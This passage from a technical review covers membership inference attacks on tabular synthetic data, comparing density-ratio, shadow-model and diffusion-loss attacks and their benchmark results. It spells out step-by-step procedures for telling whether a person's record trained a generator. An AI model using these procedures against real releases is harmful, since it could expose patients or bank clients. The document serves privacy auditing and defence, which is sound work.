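Each term is large when a synthetic record is close to the target and reference records are rare there. Gen-LRA is therefore more similar to DOMIAS than the objection implies. Both measure an excess of synthetic records in sparse regions, but DOMIAS evaluates one ratio at the target, while Gen-LRA adds up similar ratios at ten synthetic records around it.

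Whether it helps to use several neighbouring synthetic records instead of one depends on how the generator memorises. Ward and colleagues simulated this with 40-column data in which half of the synthetic records were noisy copies of training records. When the copies were nearly exact, one neighbour was enough. DOMIAS, the nearest-record attack and Gen-LRA with one neighbour (k = 1) all had an AUC of about 0.69, and using ten neighbours reduced the share of members identified at a false positive rate of zero. With moderate noise, no single synthetic record was a reliable copy, and Gen-LRA with ten neighbours clearly beat the other attacks. With heavy noise, all the attacks did no better than chance.

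### Results across generators and datasets

These attacks use only synthetic and reference records, so the same code runs on the output of GANs, diffusion models and language models that write tables. Ward and colleagues tested Gen-LRA and eight other attacks on nine generators, including CTGAN, two diffusion models (TabDDPM and TabSyn) and RealTabFormer, a language model that writes each row as text. They generated 1,525 synthetic tables from repeated runs on 35 public datasets. Each time, they used 80% of the real rows for training, 10% as reference data and 10% as non-members.

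In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar benchmark on 48 datasets to test a software library of attacks. The table below combines results from both benchmarks. The AUC and TPR columns each give averages over the 100 Gen-LRA benchmark runs with the most detected leakage by that measure. The ranks are averages among ten attacks, where 1 is best.

| Attack | Best AUC, share of runs (Gen-LRA benchmark) | AUC, top 100 runs | TPR at 10% FPR, top 100 runs | Mean rank by AUC (*Synth-MIA*) | Mean run time (*Synth-MIA*) |
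|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 38.6% | 0.589 | 21.1% | 4.00 | 27.1 s |
| Data Plagiarism Index | 10.7% | 0.526 | 11.4% | 3.60 | 0.1 s |
| DOMIAS | 10.0% | 0.546 | 14.0% | 5.23 | 0.5 s |
| Classifier, synthetic against reference | 16.0% | 0.557 | 14.4% | 4.92 | 2.8 s |
| Nearest synthetic record | 9.0% | 0.579 | 17.5% | 4.93 | 0.1 s |
| Nearest record, calibrated | 12.0% | 0.570 | 17.1% | 4.57 | 0.2 s |

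In its own benchmark, Gen-LRA was the best attack more than twice as often as any other, but its lead in the amount of leakage detected was much smaller. In the runs with the most leakage, its AUC was only 0.01 above that of the plain nearest-record attack. The gap was larger at low false-positive rates, which matter more. With no false positives, Gen-LRA identified 5.1% of members, compared with 3.7% for the calibrated nearest-record attack and 2.4% for DOMIAS.

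*Synth-MIA* reports less favourable results for Gen-LRA, which had the best AUC in 25.4% of runs but a worse average rank than the much faster Data Plagiarism Index. In Ward and colleagues' study of combined attacks across 57 datasets, the index had the best AUC more often than any other single attack, but in only 16.2% of runs. Rankings like these are unstable because most generators leaked little on average, and when several attacks have AUCs close to 0.5, small random differences decide which one comes first.

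The three benchmarks come from the same research group, which also developed the two attacks that rank highest in them. An independent comparison that includes Gen-LRA would be more convincing. Even in its most favourable benchmark, Gen-LRA came first in only about 40% of runs, so an auditor who relied on it alone would often not be using the strongest available attack.

The generators that leaked the most also tended to produce the most useful data. In the Gen-LRA benchmark, RealTabFormer, TabSyn and a generator based on random forests produced the most realistic data and had the highest average AUCs. PATE-GAN with ε = 1 had the lowest average AUC, about 0.518, and produced the least useful data. RealTabFormer produced 42 of the 100 runs with the highest AUCs, probably because it often generates nearly exact copies of training rows.

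### Where density comparisons break down

As the number of columns grows, records spread out, and the density estimate at any point depends on very few of them. In the 2024 paper on the Data Plagiarism Index, Ward and colleagues tested DOMIAS on the Adult dataset, which had 109 columns after they turned every category into a yes-or-no column. The density estimates failed to converge, and the attack did no better than guessing. The Gen-LRA benchmark went up to only about 100 columns, so its results may not carry over to wider tables. Hospital time series are far wider, and Zhumagambetov and colleagues found the flow-based version of DOMIAS ineffective on them even when they gave it the training data in place of synthetic data.

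A more powerful estimator does not necessarily solve the problem. When Ward and colleagues replaced the kernel estimator in Gen-LRA with BNAF, a normalising flow, the attack missed the strongest leaks. Its best AUCs were around 0.56, compared with more than 0.65 for the kernel version. They offer two plausible reasons. BNAF learns the overall shape of the data and has no bandwidth that an attacker can match to the scale of memorisation. Its training is also partly random, so two fits differ for reasons other than the one added record. However, they used only 250 reference rows in this test, and van Breugel and colleagues had found that flows need more data than kernels, so the result is weak evidence about attackers with large reference sets.

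Other attacks avoid estimating a density over all columns. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak, Basak and Jana, 2026) estimates the density of a single number per record, its distance to the nearest synthetic neighbour. MAMA-MIA, which *TAMIS* (2025) describes as inspired by DOMIAS, compares statistics that the generator probably used during training, so the attacker has to know the type of generator and its settings.

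Tables that mix numbers and categories are also a problem, because a bell curve needs distances between values, and categories have none. Ward and colleagues number the categories for Gen-LRA and DOMIAS, which keeps the table narrow but imposes an order that the categories do not have. If "married" is 1, "divorced" is 2 and "widowed" is 3, the estimator treats a divorced person as halfway between the other two. This crude numbering still worked best in their tests. In the 100 strongest runs, it gave Gen-LRA an average AUC of 0.616, compared with 0.594 when a neural network converted the rows to numbers and 0.575 with principal component analysis, which compresses the columns into fewer combined ones. The auditor's choice of encoding can therefore lower the leakage that an audit reports. The invariance proof does not rule this out, because it covers only exact densities and conversions that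 lose no information.

Unrepresentative reference data can mislead the attack more systematically. If the reference hospital treats few young patients, the attack underestimates the real density for all young patients and gives high scores to young non-members as well as young members. Van Breugel and colleagues tested a version of this with synthetic data on people with diabetes and reference data that also included people without it. As they increased the share without diabetes from zero to 80%, the attack became steadily weaker, but with small to moderate shifts it was still better than using no reference data.

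Attackers can use imperfect reference data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues found that intensive care records from other American hospitals worked about as well as holdout data from the hospital under attack. Without any reference records, Van Breugel and colleagues improved on synthetic density alone by using only the mean and standard deviation of one column, median income. They recommend that data holders use reference data from the same population as the training data in their own tests, because this measures the worst case.

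Language models can also memorise in a way that these attacks are not designed to detect. A language model writes a number as a string of digits, and may repeat a long string from a training row without producing a row that is numerically close to it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) presents LevAtt, an attack that compares the digit strings. It separated members from non-members almost perfectly for some of the newest generators. A low density ratio is therefore weak evidence that a table written by a language model is safe.

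## Attacks that simulate the generator with shadow models

A shadow-model attack learns from examples how one particular record changes a generator's output, whereas density comparisons apply one rule to every record. The attacker trains many generators of the target model's type, some with the target record and some without, and looks for differences between the tables the two groups produce. Training so many generators takes a great deal of computation. Yao and colleagues regard an attack of this kind as the state of the art against older tabular generators.

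### Building an attack on one record

Shadow models come from research on classifiers, where *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) used them to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. For generators, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, describe the following procedure:

1. The attacker draws many datasets from the reference data, each one record smaller than the real training dataset.
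2. The attacker adds the target record to half of these datasets and a random other record to each of the rest.
3. The attacker trains a generator on each dataset and samples a synthetic table from it.
4. The attacker reduces each synthetic table to a list of numbers, called features, and labels it "in" or "out" according to whether the generator saw the target.
5. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the features.
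6. The attacker computes the same features for the published table and gives them to the classifier.

The classifier works only for this target, so to attack a second person, the attacker must start again from step 2. To test the classifier, researchers train further generators with and without the target and run it on their output. The AUC measures how well the classifier distinguishes tables made with the target from those made without, so it describes the risk to that one person.

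The attacker needs to know the type of generator and its settings, but not its trained weights. Ward and colleagues object that this assumption is unrealistic and makes TAPAS, a software toolbox for such attacks, awkward to use with new generators. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), who introduced the toolbox, defend the assumption as consistent with good security practice, presumably because the privacy of a release should not depend on keeping its method secret. They also allow for an attacker who is unsure of the settings and tries plausible ones across the shadow models. The objection has little force when a data holder tests its own generator, because the holder already knows the generator's type and settings.

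### Turning a synthetic table into features

Stadler and colleagues, who introduced shadow-model attacks on synthetic tables, used three sets of features: basic statistics (such as each column's mean and standard deviation), histograms of the columns, and correlations between columns. These features describe the whole table, so one person barely changes most of them. In a table of 1,000 patients, replacing a 60-year-old with a 24-year-old lowers the mean age by 0.036 years.

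Houssiau and colleagues proposed features that depend on the target. They pick random subsets of the columns and, for each subset, count the synthetic records that have the target's values in all of those columns. Suppose the target is a leukaemia patient aged 20–39 from a district called Hill, and a hospital publishes these six synthetic patients:

| Synthetic patient | Age | District | Cancer |
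|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–39 | Valley | Leukaemia |
| 2 | 20–39 | Hill | Breast |
| 3 | 40–59 | Hill | Leukaemia |
| 4 | 40–59 | Valley | Breast |
| 5 | 60–79 | Valley | Lung |
| 6 | 60–79 | Valley | Breast |

No row matches the target in all three columns, so the table contains no copy of the target. The counts of rows that match in one or two columns are still informative. The next table compares them with the average counts the attacker would see in the shadow tables. These averages assume that 10% of real patients are aged 20–39, 20% live in Hill and 5% have leukaemia, that these traits are independent, and that the generator preserves such shares on average.

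| Columns that must match | Count in published table | Average without target | Average with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| District | 2 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Cancer | 2 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Age and district | 1 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Age and cancer | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| District and cancer | 1 | 0.06 | 1.05 |

All six counts are closer to the averages for tables made with the target, so the classifier would probably answer "in". The rare pairs are the best evidence. A leukaemia patient from Hill would appear in about 68% of tables made with the target and 4% of tables made without. By comparison, two or more patients from Hill, with any cancer, would appear in 59% of tables made with the target and 35% of tables made without.

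The target raises each count by roughly one, however large the count already is. Meeus and colleagues give the same intuition for the attack. In a table of 1,000 patients, about 200 would come from Hill, and that number varies by a dozen or more through chance alone, so one extra patient would not be noticeable. One extra patient would be noticeable in a combination that normally appears in only one table out of a hundred.

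Meeus and colleagues extended the attack to numerical columns, where exact matches are rare, by counting records whose values are less than or equal to the target's. This version, which Yao and colleagues call extended-TAPAS, feeds 100,000 counts to a random forest, so the attacker does not have to guess which combination of columns will reveal the target. Census data with 17 columns have 131,072 such combinations.

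Houssiau and colleagues compared the features on the record of one unusual person in British census data. The matching counts reached an AUC of 0.70, and the attack by Stadler and colleagues reached 0.63. A test on one record and one generator is weak evidence on its own, but Meeus and colleagues also found that the counts consistently beat the alternatives.

### Outliers and the price of protecting them

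Stadler and colleagues attacked ten records, five chosen at random and five chosen for a rare value, and found that synthetic data can expose unusual people.

Yao and colleagues traced one such leak to a single value in the Adult income data, where only one person's native country is the Netherlands. When they trained CTGAN with this person, 92% of the synthetic tables contained somebody from the Netherlands, and when they trained it without them, none did. Extended-TAPAS reached an AUC of 0.94 against this record, although every table passed the distance-to-closest-record check. An attacker who only looked for the Netherlands would have done slightly better, with an AUC of 0.96 (0.92 plus half of the remaining 0.08), but Extended-TAPAS does not require the attacker to know in advance which value to look for. The leak is this clear only because nobody else in the Adult data could have produced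 the value. An outsider who thought that another Dutch person might have been in the training data would learn less.

Stadler and colleagues argue that nobody can predict which patterns a synthetic data generator will keep. The gain in privacy therefore varies greatly from one record to another, and the loss of usefulness is hard to foresee. A publisher who instead removed the country column would know exactly what the data had lost. In their tests, differentially private generators protected the targets when they hid the signal of individual records, but this made the data significantly less useful.

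Even when software is private in theory, its protection depends on correct code. Houssiau and colleagues point to "leaky categories", a flaw that Stadler and colleagues had exploited in such software. If a program copies the list of possible countries from the real table, a rare country can reveal that a person's record was in that table, however much noise the program adds later.

An attack can also achieve far less than the formal limit allows. Meeus and colleagues attacked PrivBayes, a differentially private Bayesian network, and failed at ε = 1, but still found some records at risk at ε = 10 and did quite well at ε = 100. Houssiau and colleagues attacked MST, another differentially private generator, with ε set to 10. They estimated the "effective epsilon", the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success, to be between 0.86 and 1.39. Ignoring the small allowance δ, differential privacy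 limits the ratio of an attack's TPR to its FPR to e^ε, which is about 22,000 at ε = 10 but no more than about 4 at the estimated effective epsilon.

This gap arose even though the attacker knew all 499 other records in the training data. Houssiau and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the formal analysis may be too cautious, the pair of datasets may not have been the worst case, or a better attack may exist. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these, so it would be unwise to treat 1.39 as the generator's real privacy limit.

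### Choosing whom to attack

Meeus and colleagues trained 4,000 shadow models for each target record, which took 1.5 to 6 hours on dedicated computers. Testing everyone in a dataset of 1,000 people could therefore take up to 250 days. Auditors usually test only a few records, so the risk they measure depends on which records they choose.

Stadler and colleagues chose outliers with a rare value in one column. Houssiau and colleagues chose the record with the lowest likelihood, calculated as the product of its values' frequencies. The first method considers only one column, and the second treats columns as independent, so both can miss records whose values are common separately but rare together, such as that of a 19-year-old widow.

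The Achilles score of Meeus and colleagues is the average distance from a record to its five nearest neighbours in the real data:

V(x) = (1/5) · [d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, x₅)]

In a table with only categorical columns, the distance d between two records is the share of columns in which they differ. If a person's five nearest neighbours differ from them in 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 of 17 columns, the person's score is the average distance, 2.6/17, or about 0.15. The auditor calculates this score for everyone and attacks the people with the highest scores. The ranking takes very little computation because it doesn't use a generator.

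For numerical columns, the distance is based on cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between a record's values and ignores their overall size. Two records can therefore have zero distance even if every rescaled value in one is twice that in the other. Meeus and colleagues overlook this when they state that only identical records have zero distance. The oversight may not matter much in practice, since they got similar results with ordinary distances.

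Tests of the score used the Adult and British census data with two generators. BayNet is a Bayesian network, and Synthpop uses decision trees to generate one column at a time. The table gives the average AUC of the matching-count attack on the ten records each method selected.

| Selection method | Census, Synthpop | Census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.618 |
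| Rare value | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.787 |
| Achilles score | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

The Achilles records were the most exposed in all four cases, by an average of 7.2 percentage points over the best of the other methods and 21 points over random selection. An auditor who tested ten random people in the census data would have concluded that BayNet leaked almost nothing. The methods' ranking on Adult with BayNet is less certain, because AUCs varied a lot within each group of ten and the Achilles records led those chosen by the likelihood method by only 0.023.

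The Achilles score helps find the people most at risk, but it misses some of them, so it is a poor way to estimate how many there are. Yao and colleagues later attacked all 1,000 people in an Adult training set for BayNet. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. A significant proportion of the vulnerable people were not among the 100 with the highest Achilles scores.

A publisher may not be able to solve the problem by deleting the records it identifies as most vulnerable. In earlier work on classifiers, removing such records made others more vulnerable. Meeus and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with synthetic data.

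### Doing without reference data

Shadow models need training data, and an outsider may not have a second set of cancer records from a similar hospital. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that most shadow-model attacks assume knowledge of the distribution of the training data. Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic is all you need*, removed this assumption by building the shadow datasets from synthetic records. They argue that this also matters legally, because European data protection law judges anonymity by the means somebody is reasonably likely to use.

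The attack was tested in two versions. In one, the attacker can draw as many records as they like from the target model. In the other, the attacker has only a published synthetic table the size of the original, trains another generator on it and uses that generator's output. Either way, the attacker then adds the target record to half of the shadow datasets and continues as before.

The tests used Synthpop and BayNet on the same two datasets, with ten high-scoring Achilles records from each. Half of the test tables came from generators trained on the target, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

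| Source of the shadow datasets | Average accuracy, matching counts |
|---|---|
| Reference data | 77.1% |
| Unlimited output of the target model | 65.5% |
| Published table only | 62.8% |
| Synthetic data without double counting (hypothetical) | 85.8% |

Without the reference data, accuracy fell by 11.6 points when the attacker had unlimited output and by 14.3 points when the attacker had only the published table. Unlimited access added only 2.7 points, so a publisher gains little by refusing to generate extra records. The scenarios ranked in the same order, with slightly lower accuracies, when the attack used a neural network that takes the synthetic rows directly as input. An accuracy of 62.8% is well above chance, but it was measured on the people most likely to be exposed, and it would not allow an attacker to be confident about any one of them.

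Part of the loss comes from what Guépin and colleagues call double counting. If the target was a member, the published table already contains traces of the target, and so does every shadow dataset made from that table, including those labelled "out". The classifier then learns the effect of adding the target a second time.

In the six-patient example, one of the six synthetic patients is a leukaemia patient from Hill. Shadow tables based on these synthetic data would contain an average of 1 such patient when made without the target and 1.83 when made with it. The published table contains one, so the classifier would label it as made without the target. With reference data, the averages were 0.06 and 1.05, so the same count indicated membership.

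To measure how much this matters, Guépin and colleagues built the shadow datasets from a generator trained without the target whenever the target was a member. Accuracy rose to 85.8%, higher than with reference data. A real attacker can't do this, because it requires a synthetic table from which the target is known to be absent. Guépin and colleagues suggest deleting the synthetic records closest to the target before building the shadow datasets, but they had not tested this and warn that it might bias those datasets.

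### Testing on random datasets or on the real one

Meeus and colleagues measured a person's risk by drawing a new random dataset for each test generator. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, argue that this measures the wrong risk, because a publisher releases synthetic data from one particular dataset, and a person who stands out in that dataset may not stand out in others. For example, the leukaemia patient from Hill may be the only such patient among the hospital's 1,000, while random samples from the same region often contain two or three.

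Their alternative keeps the real dataset fixed. Half of the test generators train on it unchanged, and the other half train on it with the target replaced by a random record from outside the dataset. Apart from that replacement, the generators differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The attack can stay the same because only the test changes.

They compared the two tests for Synthpop and BayNet, with 1,000 people in each training dataset. The average AUC hardly changed. For Synthpop and 500 people in the Adult data, it was 0.600 on random datasets and 0.601 on the real one. But individual AUCs varied more on the real dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.092 instead of 0.060. The two tests gave AUCs that differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of all 1,000 people, and by up to 0.26.

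This matters most for the people at highest risk. If an AUC above 0.8 counts as high risk, the test on random datasets missed 94% of the high-risk people for Synthpop on both datasets. For BayNet, it missed 73% on Adult and 67% on the census data. Chance explains little of this, because with 1,000 test generators the AUC varied by only about 0.01 between repetitions. The miss rates do exaggerate the usual error, since someone whose AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.79 counts as missed. They also don't include people the test wrongly classified as high-risk.

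Guépin and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for small datasets, because an outlier in one large sample is more likely to be an outlier in the next. They lacked the computing power to test this properly. Either way, a data holder about to publish one table has a strong reason to test on the real dataset. Random datasets are still suitable for comparing generators in general.

Knowing the real dataset can also improve the attack. Guépin and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the entire training dataset except whether it includes the target, and trains the shadow models on that dataset instead of on reference data. For Synthpop on Adult, this raised the average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792. On random datasets, the equivalent attacker improved only from 0.600 to 0.636. Few outsiders would know so much, so 0.792 overstates the risk from them, but a data holder can run this attack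 in its own tests.

None of this reduces the computation the method needs. Yao and colleagues, who also tested on the real dataset, used 1,000 shadow models to build each attack and 1,000 more generators to evaluate it. That is feasible for a Bayesian network trained on 1,000 rows, but not for most neural generators. Against diffusion models, they used only 20 shadow datasets and trained one attack for all records.

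## Attacks on diffusion models for tables

The weights of a diffusion model reveal more about its training records than the weights of a GAN's generator do. The network that generates synthetic records in a diffusion model is trained directly on real ones, whereas in a GAN only the discriminator is. Anyone who has the diffusion model's weights can therefore compute its training loss on any record, and most attacks on diffusion models use this loss to infer membership.

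### Why members have a lower loss

The attacker computes the loss as in training, by mixing random noise ε into a record x₀ at a noise level t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε

The loss is the squared error of the network's noise prediction, ε_θ(xₜ, t), where θ stands for the weights:

loss = ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

Training lowers this loss on the training records, and other real records benefit only as far as they resemble them. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, worked out what the network would predict if training minimised the loss perfectly:

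ε*(xₜ, t) = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ·m) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

Here m is a weighted average of the training records. The weight of each training record xᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ·xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ)), so records close to the noisy one get the most weight. In effect, the ideal network estimates which training record the noisy one came from and treats the remainder as noise.

Suppose a table has one numerical column, and the training records are −1, 0 and 2. At a low noise level with ᾱₜ = 0.99, the attacker tests the member 2 with noise of 0.5, which gives a noisy value of 0.995 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.04. Only the training record 2 affects the prediction noticeably, so the ideal network predicts (2.04 − 1.99)/0.1 = 0.5, and the loss is zero. The attacker then tests the non-member 1.5 with the same noise, which gives a noisy value of 1.54. The closest training record is still 2, so the network predicts about −4.5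 instead of 0.5, and the loss is about 25.

At high noise levels, all the training records get similar weights and the prediction is much the same for every record, so the difference disappears. Real networks also fall short of the ideal prediction at the lowest noise levels, where it jumps from one training record to the next. Do and Alabi found that attacks on image models worked best at low noise levels, but not at the lowest.

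A low loss does not prove membership. If a non-member lies in the middle of several training records, their average may almost equal it. Some records are also easier than others for any model. In *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, Joseph and Hoshen (2026) found that the losses of members and non-members overlapped by 45% on a set of small photographs, even at the noise level that best separated them. The same difficulty led Chen and colleagues to calibrate their distance attacks on GANs.

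### The MIDST challenge and its three generators

Much of the evidence on tables comes from the MIDST challenge, which Canada's Vector Institute ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organisers, Shafieinejad and colleagues, used the Berka dataset, which holds about a million transactions by some 5,300 clients of a Czech bank. They trained each model on a sample of 20,000 transactions, each with only eight columns, four numerical and four categorical.

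For each type of generator, entrants received 30 shadow models and a list of the rows used to train them. They then scored candidate rows for 20 development models, with a live scoreboard, and for 20 final models, which decided the ranking. Half of the candidates were members of the training data. White-box entrants had the trained models and their synthetic output, while black-box entrants had only the output. The white-box and black-box settings each had one track for single tables and one for linked tables.

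Entrants in the single-table tracks could attack either of two generators, TabDDPM or TabSyn. TabDDPM adds Gaussian noise to the numerical columns. In categorical columns, each noising step usually keeps the current category but occasionally replaces it with a random one, until no information about the original remains. The network learns to reverse both processes, so an attack that uses only the Gaussian loss leaves out the network's error on the categorical columns.

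TabSyn avoids mixing two kinds of noise by running its diffusion model entirely on continuous numbers. It first trains a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. One converts each row into a list of continuous numbers, called its latent representation, and the other converts that list back into a row. To make a synthetic row, TabSyn generates a new latent representation from noise and decodes it.

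The linked-table tracks used ClavaDDPM, which builds on TabDDPM. A bank account has many transactions, and synthetic transactions need to fit the account they belong to. ClavaDDPM sorts linked rows into clusters and uses the cluster labels to represent the relation between the tables. When it generates transactions for a synthetic account, it steers them towards that account's cluster. Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) argue in *FERMI* that this changes only how the model generates rows, so the underlying network should leak as much as TabDDPM's. The results below do not fully support this.

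### SecMI and the plain loss

Researchers first developed membership inference attacks on diffusion models using image models. *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) used the plain loss as the membership score. In *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023), a loss attack at low noise levels identified every member at a false positive rate of 0.01% in the most extreme case.

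SecMI, which Duan and colleagues designed for images in 2023, removes the random noise from the calculation. It works as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise ε̂ in the current version of the record, starting from the clean one. The attacker uses this to estimate the clean record, f = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε̂)/√ᾱₜ, and moves up one noise level: xₜ₊₁ = √ᾱₜ₊₁·f + √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁)·ε̂. Repeating this up to the chosen level t gives a noisy record x̃ₜ that involves no chance.
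2. The attacker takes one more step up in the same way, and then one step back down with a new prediction from the network.
3. The score is the squared distance between the result and x̃ₜ. A small distance suggests membership.

If the network predicted the same noise in the noising step and the denoising step, the two steps would cancel and the distance would be zero. SecMI therefore measures how much two neighbouring predictions differ, on the assumption that they differ less for members.

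In Joseph and Hoshen's tests on small photographs, SecMI had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the plain loss. But on bank transactions, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* that SecMI did little better than guessing against TabDDPM, while the plain loss with one fixed noise sample reached an AUC of 0.670.

*Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cheng and Bahmani, 2025) offers a likely explanation: summing SecMI's errors over all numerical columns obscures the few columns that are informative. Cheng and Bahmani attacked TabDDPM on two public datasets, one about online shoppers and one about credit card defaults. The summed errors separated members from non-members hardly better than chance, but in a few columns the errors were consistently higher for non-members. When Cheng and Bahmani gave each column's error separately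 to a neural network, the AUC rose to 0.97 on the shopper data and 0.83 on the credit card data.

These high AUCs exaggerate what most attackers could do. Cheng and Bahmani trained their network on a fifth of the records, labelled as members or non-members of the training data of the very model under attack, so the attacker already knew the membership status of thousands of people. They also trained TabDDPM for 50,000 passes through the data, which makes overfitting more likely. Even with these advantages, the attack identified only 5.7% of members in the credit card data at an FPR of 1%, compared with 75.4% in the shoppers data. When they cut the credit card data from 30,000 rows to 12,330, the size of the shoppers data, the figure rose to 94.4%.

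The plain loss also has a weakness, because the result depends on the noise. Wu and colleagues tried 1,000 draws of noise, applying each to every record, and the attack ranged from no better than guessing to moderately successful. This is probably because a bank transaction has few columns. The loss for a photograph averages thousands of errors, so the choice of noise changes it little, whereas the loss for a transaction depends on only a handful. The table shows how the noise level and the choice of noise affected the white-box attacks of Wu and colleagues.

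| Attack | TabDDPM, AUC | TabDDPM, TPR at 10% FPR | ClavaDDPM, AUC | ClavaDDPM, TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, t = 10 | 0.654 | 21.3% | 0.606 | 20.6% |
| Plain loss, t = 50 | 0.670 | 24.7% | 0.617 | 22.1% |
| Plain loss, t = 200 | 0.595 | 17.2% | 0.579 | 16.8% |
| Plain loss, t = 1,000 | 0.500 | 10.2% | 0.500 | 10.4% |
| Best of 1,000 noises, t = 50 | 0.726 | 36.3% | 0.641 | 28.9% |
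| Network trained on many losses | 0.787 | 44.8% | 0.720 | 32.2% |

As the theory predicts, the signal is strongest at low noise levels and vanishes at the highest. Picking the best of 1,000 noises raises the AUC against TabDDPM from 0.670 to 0.726, but a real attacker could not do this, because finding the best noise for a model requires knowing which records are members.

### The Tartan Federer attack

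Wu and colleagues, who entered the challenge as the team Tartan Federer, avoided the choice by using hundreds of noises at once and letting a small neural network learn what to make of the losses. Their white-box attack has five steps:

1. The attacker draws a set of random noises, 300 for TabDDPM or 500 for ClavaDDPM, and keeps it fixed from then on.
2. For a record whose membership in a shadow model is known, the attacker computes the shadow model's loss with every noise at seven low noise levels (t = 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100). This gives 300 × 7 = 2,100 losses per record for TabDDPM and 3,500 for ClavaDDPM.
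3. The attacker repeats this for many members and non-members of 20 shadow models. For TabDDPM, Wu and colleagues used 6,000 records per model, or 120,000 in total.
4. A three-layer neural network learns to predict membership from the losses. The other ten shadow models serve to check that it works on models it has not learned from, and to choose its settings.
5. The attacker computes the same losses for the target record on the target model, with the same noises, and the network turns them into a membership score.

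The noises have to stay the same so that each of the 2,100 numbers has the same meaning for every model. The network can then learn which combinations of noise and level are informative.

This attack needs far fewer shadow models than the attacks on single records in the previous section, which needed thousands of generators for each target. The same 30 shadow models are enough for all records, because the network learns how membership affects the losses in general. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026) found in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* that one shadow model worked nearly as well.

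The trained network reaches an AUC of 0.787 against TabDDPM, much higher than the plain loss and also higher than the best single noise. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the neural network, because Wu and colleagues do not report results for the simpler alternative of averaging the loss over all 300 noises.

ClavaDDPM was harder to attack than TabDDPM, even with the plain loss, which counts against the argument that the two leak equally. Mahyar and colleagues themselves say that the denoising network uses the cluster label. If so, clustering would affect more than the generation of rows.

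Yan Pang, the runner-up in the white-box single-table track, used gradients instead of losses. The gradient of the loss on a record shows how to change each weight so that the model fits the record better. If the model already fits the record well, little change is needed, so members and non-members tend to have different gradients. Pang and colleagues had developed the method for images in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023). A gradient contains one number per weight, so it could in principle reveal more than a loss, but computing it requires the weights, whereas a loss attack needs only the network's predictions on noisy records. Pang's attack identified 39% of members at an FPR of 10%, compared with 46% for Tartan Federer.

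Attacks on image models have since improved a lot. Do and Alabi's attack also estimates how widely the training records around the target are spread, to recognise non-members in the middle of a cluster. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 50.8% of members on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier attack with the same number of queries. Joseph and Hoshen take the logarithm of the loss at one noise level and subtract the average of the log losses at a lower and a higher level. A difficult image has a high loss at all three levels, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of difficulty. This attack caught 62.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, twice as many as the best attack they compared it with.

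Neither paper tested its attack on tables, and SecMI's failure is a good reason not to assume that the gains will carry over. Tartan Federer's network also takes the losses at seven noise levels as input, so it may already have learned to make a comparison like Joseph and Hoshen's. Still, both attacks need only the diffusion model's predictions for chosen records, so a data holder could easily try them.

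### Attacks with only the synthetic table

A black-box attacker can't compute the target model's loss, so Wu and colleagues computed losses on a surrogate. They trained this new diffusion model on the published synthetic rows, using the same model type and settings as the target. If the synthetic data has an excess of rows close to a training record, the surrogate reproduces that excess and gives the record a low loss. The excess carries over in the same way in Hayes and colleagues' surrogate attack on GANs.

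Attacks lose much of the membership signal when they use losses from surrogate models instead of the target's own. Against a TabDDPM model of census data, Mahyar and colleagues identified 64.0% of members with the target's losses and 34.8% with the surrogates' losses, at a false positive rate of 10%. The surrogate result is still more than three times the 10% expected by chance.

*MIA-EPT* describes a cheaper attack that does not require a new diffusion model for each target. It assumes that a generator which has memorised a row produces data from which the values in that row are easier to predict:

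1. The attacker trains shadow models and generates a synthetic table from each.
2. For every column of each synthetic table, the attacker trains an ordinary model to predict that column from the others.
3. The attacker applies these predictors to real rows whose membership is known, hiding one value at a time. For a bank transaction, one predictor guesses the amount from the type, the balance and so on, another guesses the type, and so on for each column.
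4. The predictions and their errors form a profile of each row. For numbers, the profile can include the size of the error and its ratio to the true value, and for categories it records whether the guess was right. It can also include the true values.
5. A classifier learns to tell the profiles of members from those of non-members. The attacker then trains new predictors on the published table and classifies the target's profile.

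Including the true values makes sense because a common transaction is easy to predict even if it was not in the training data. A classifier given those values can learn what error to expect for that kind of row.

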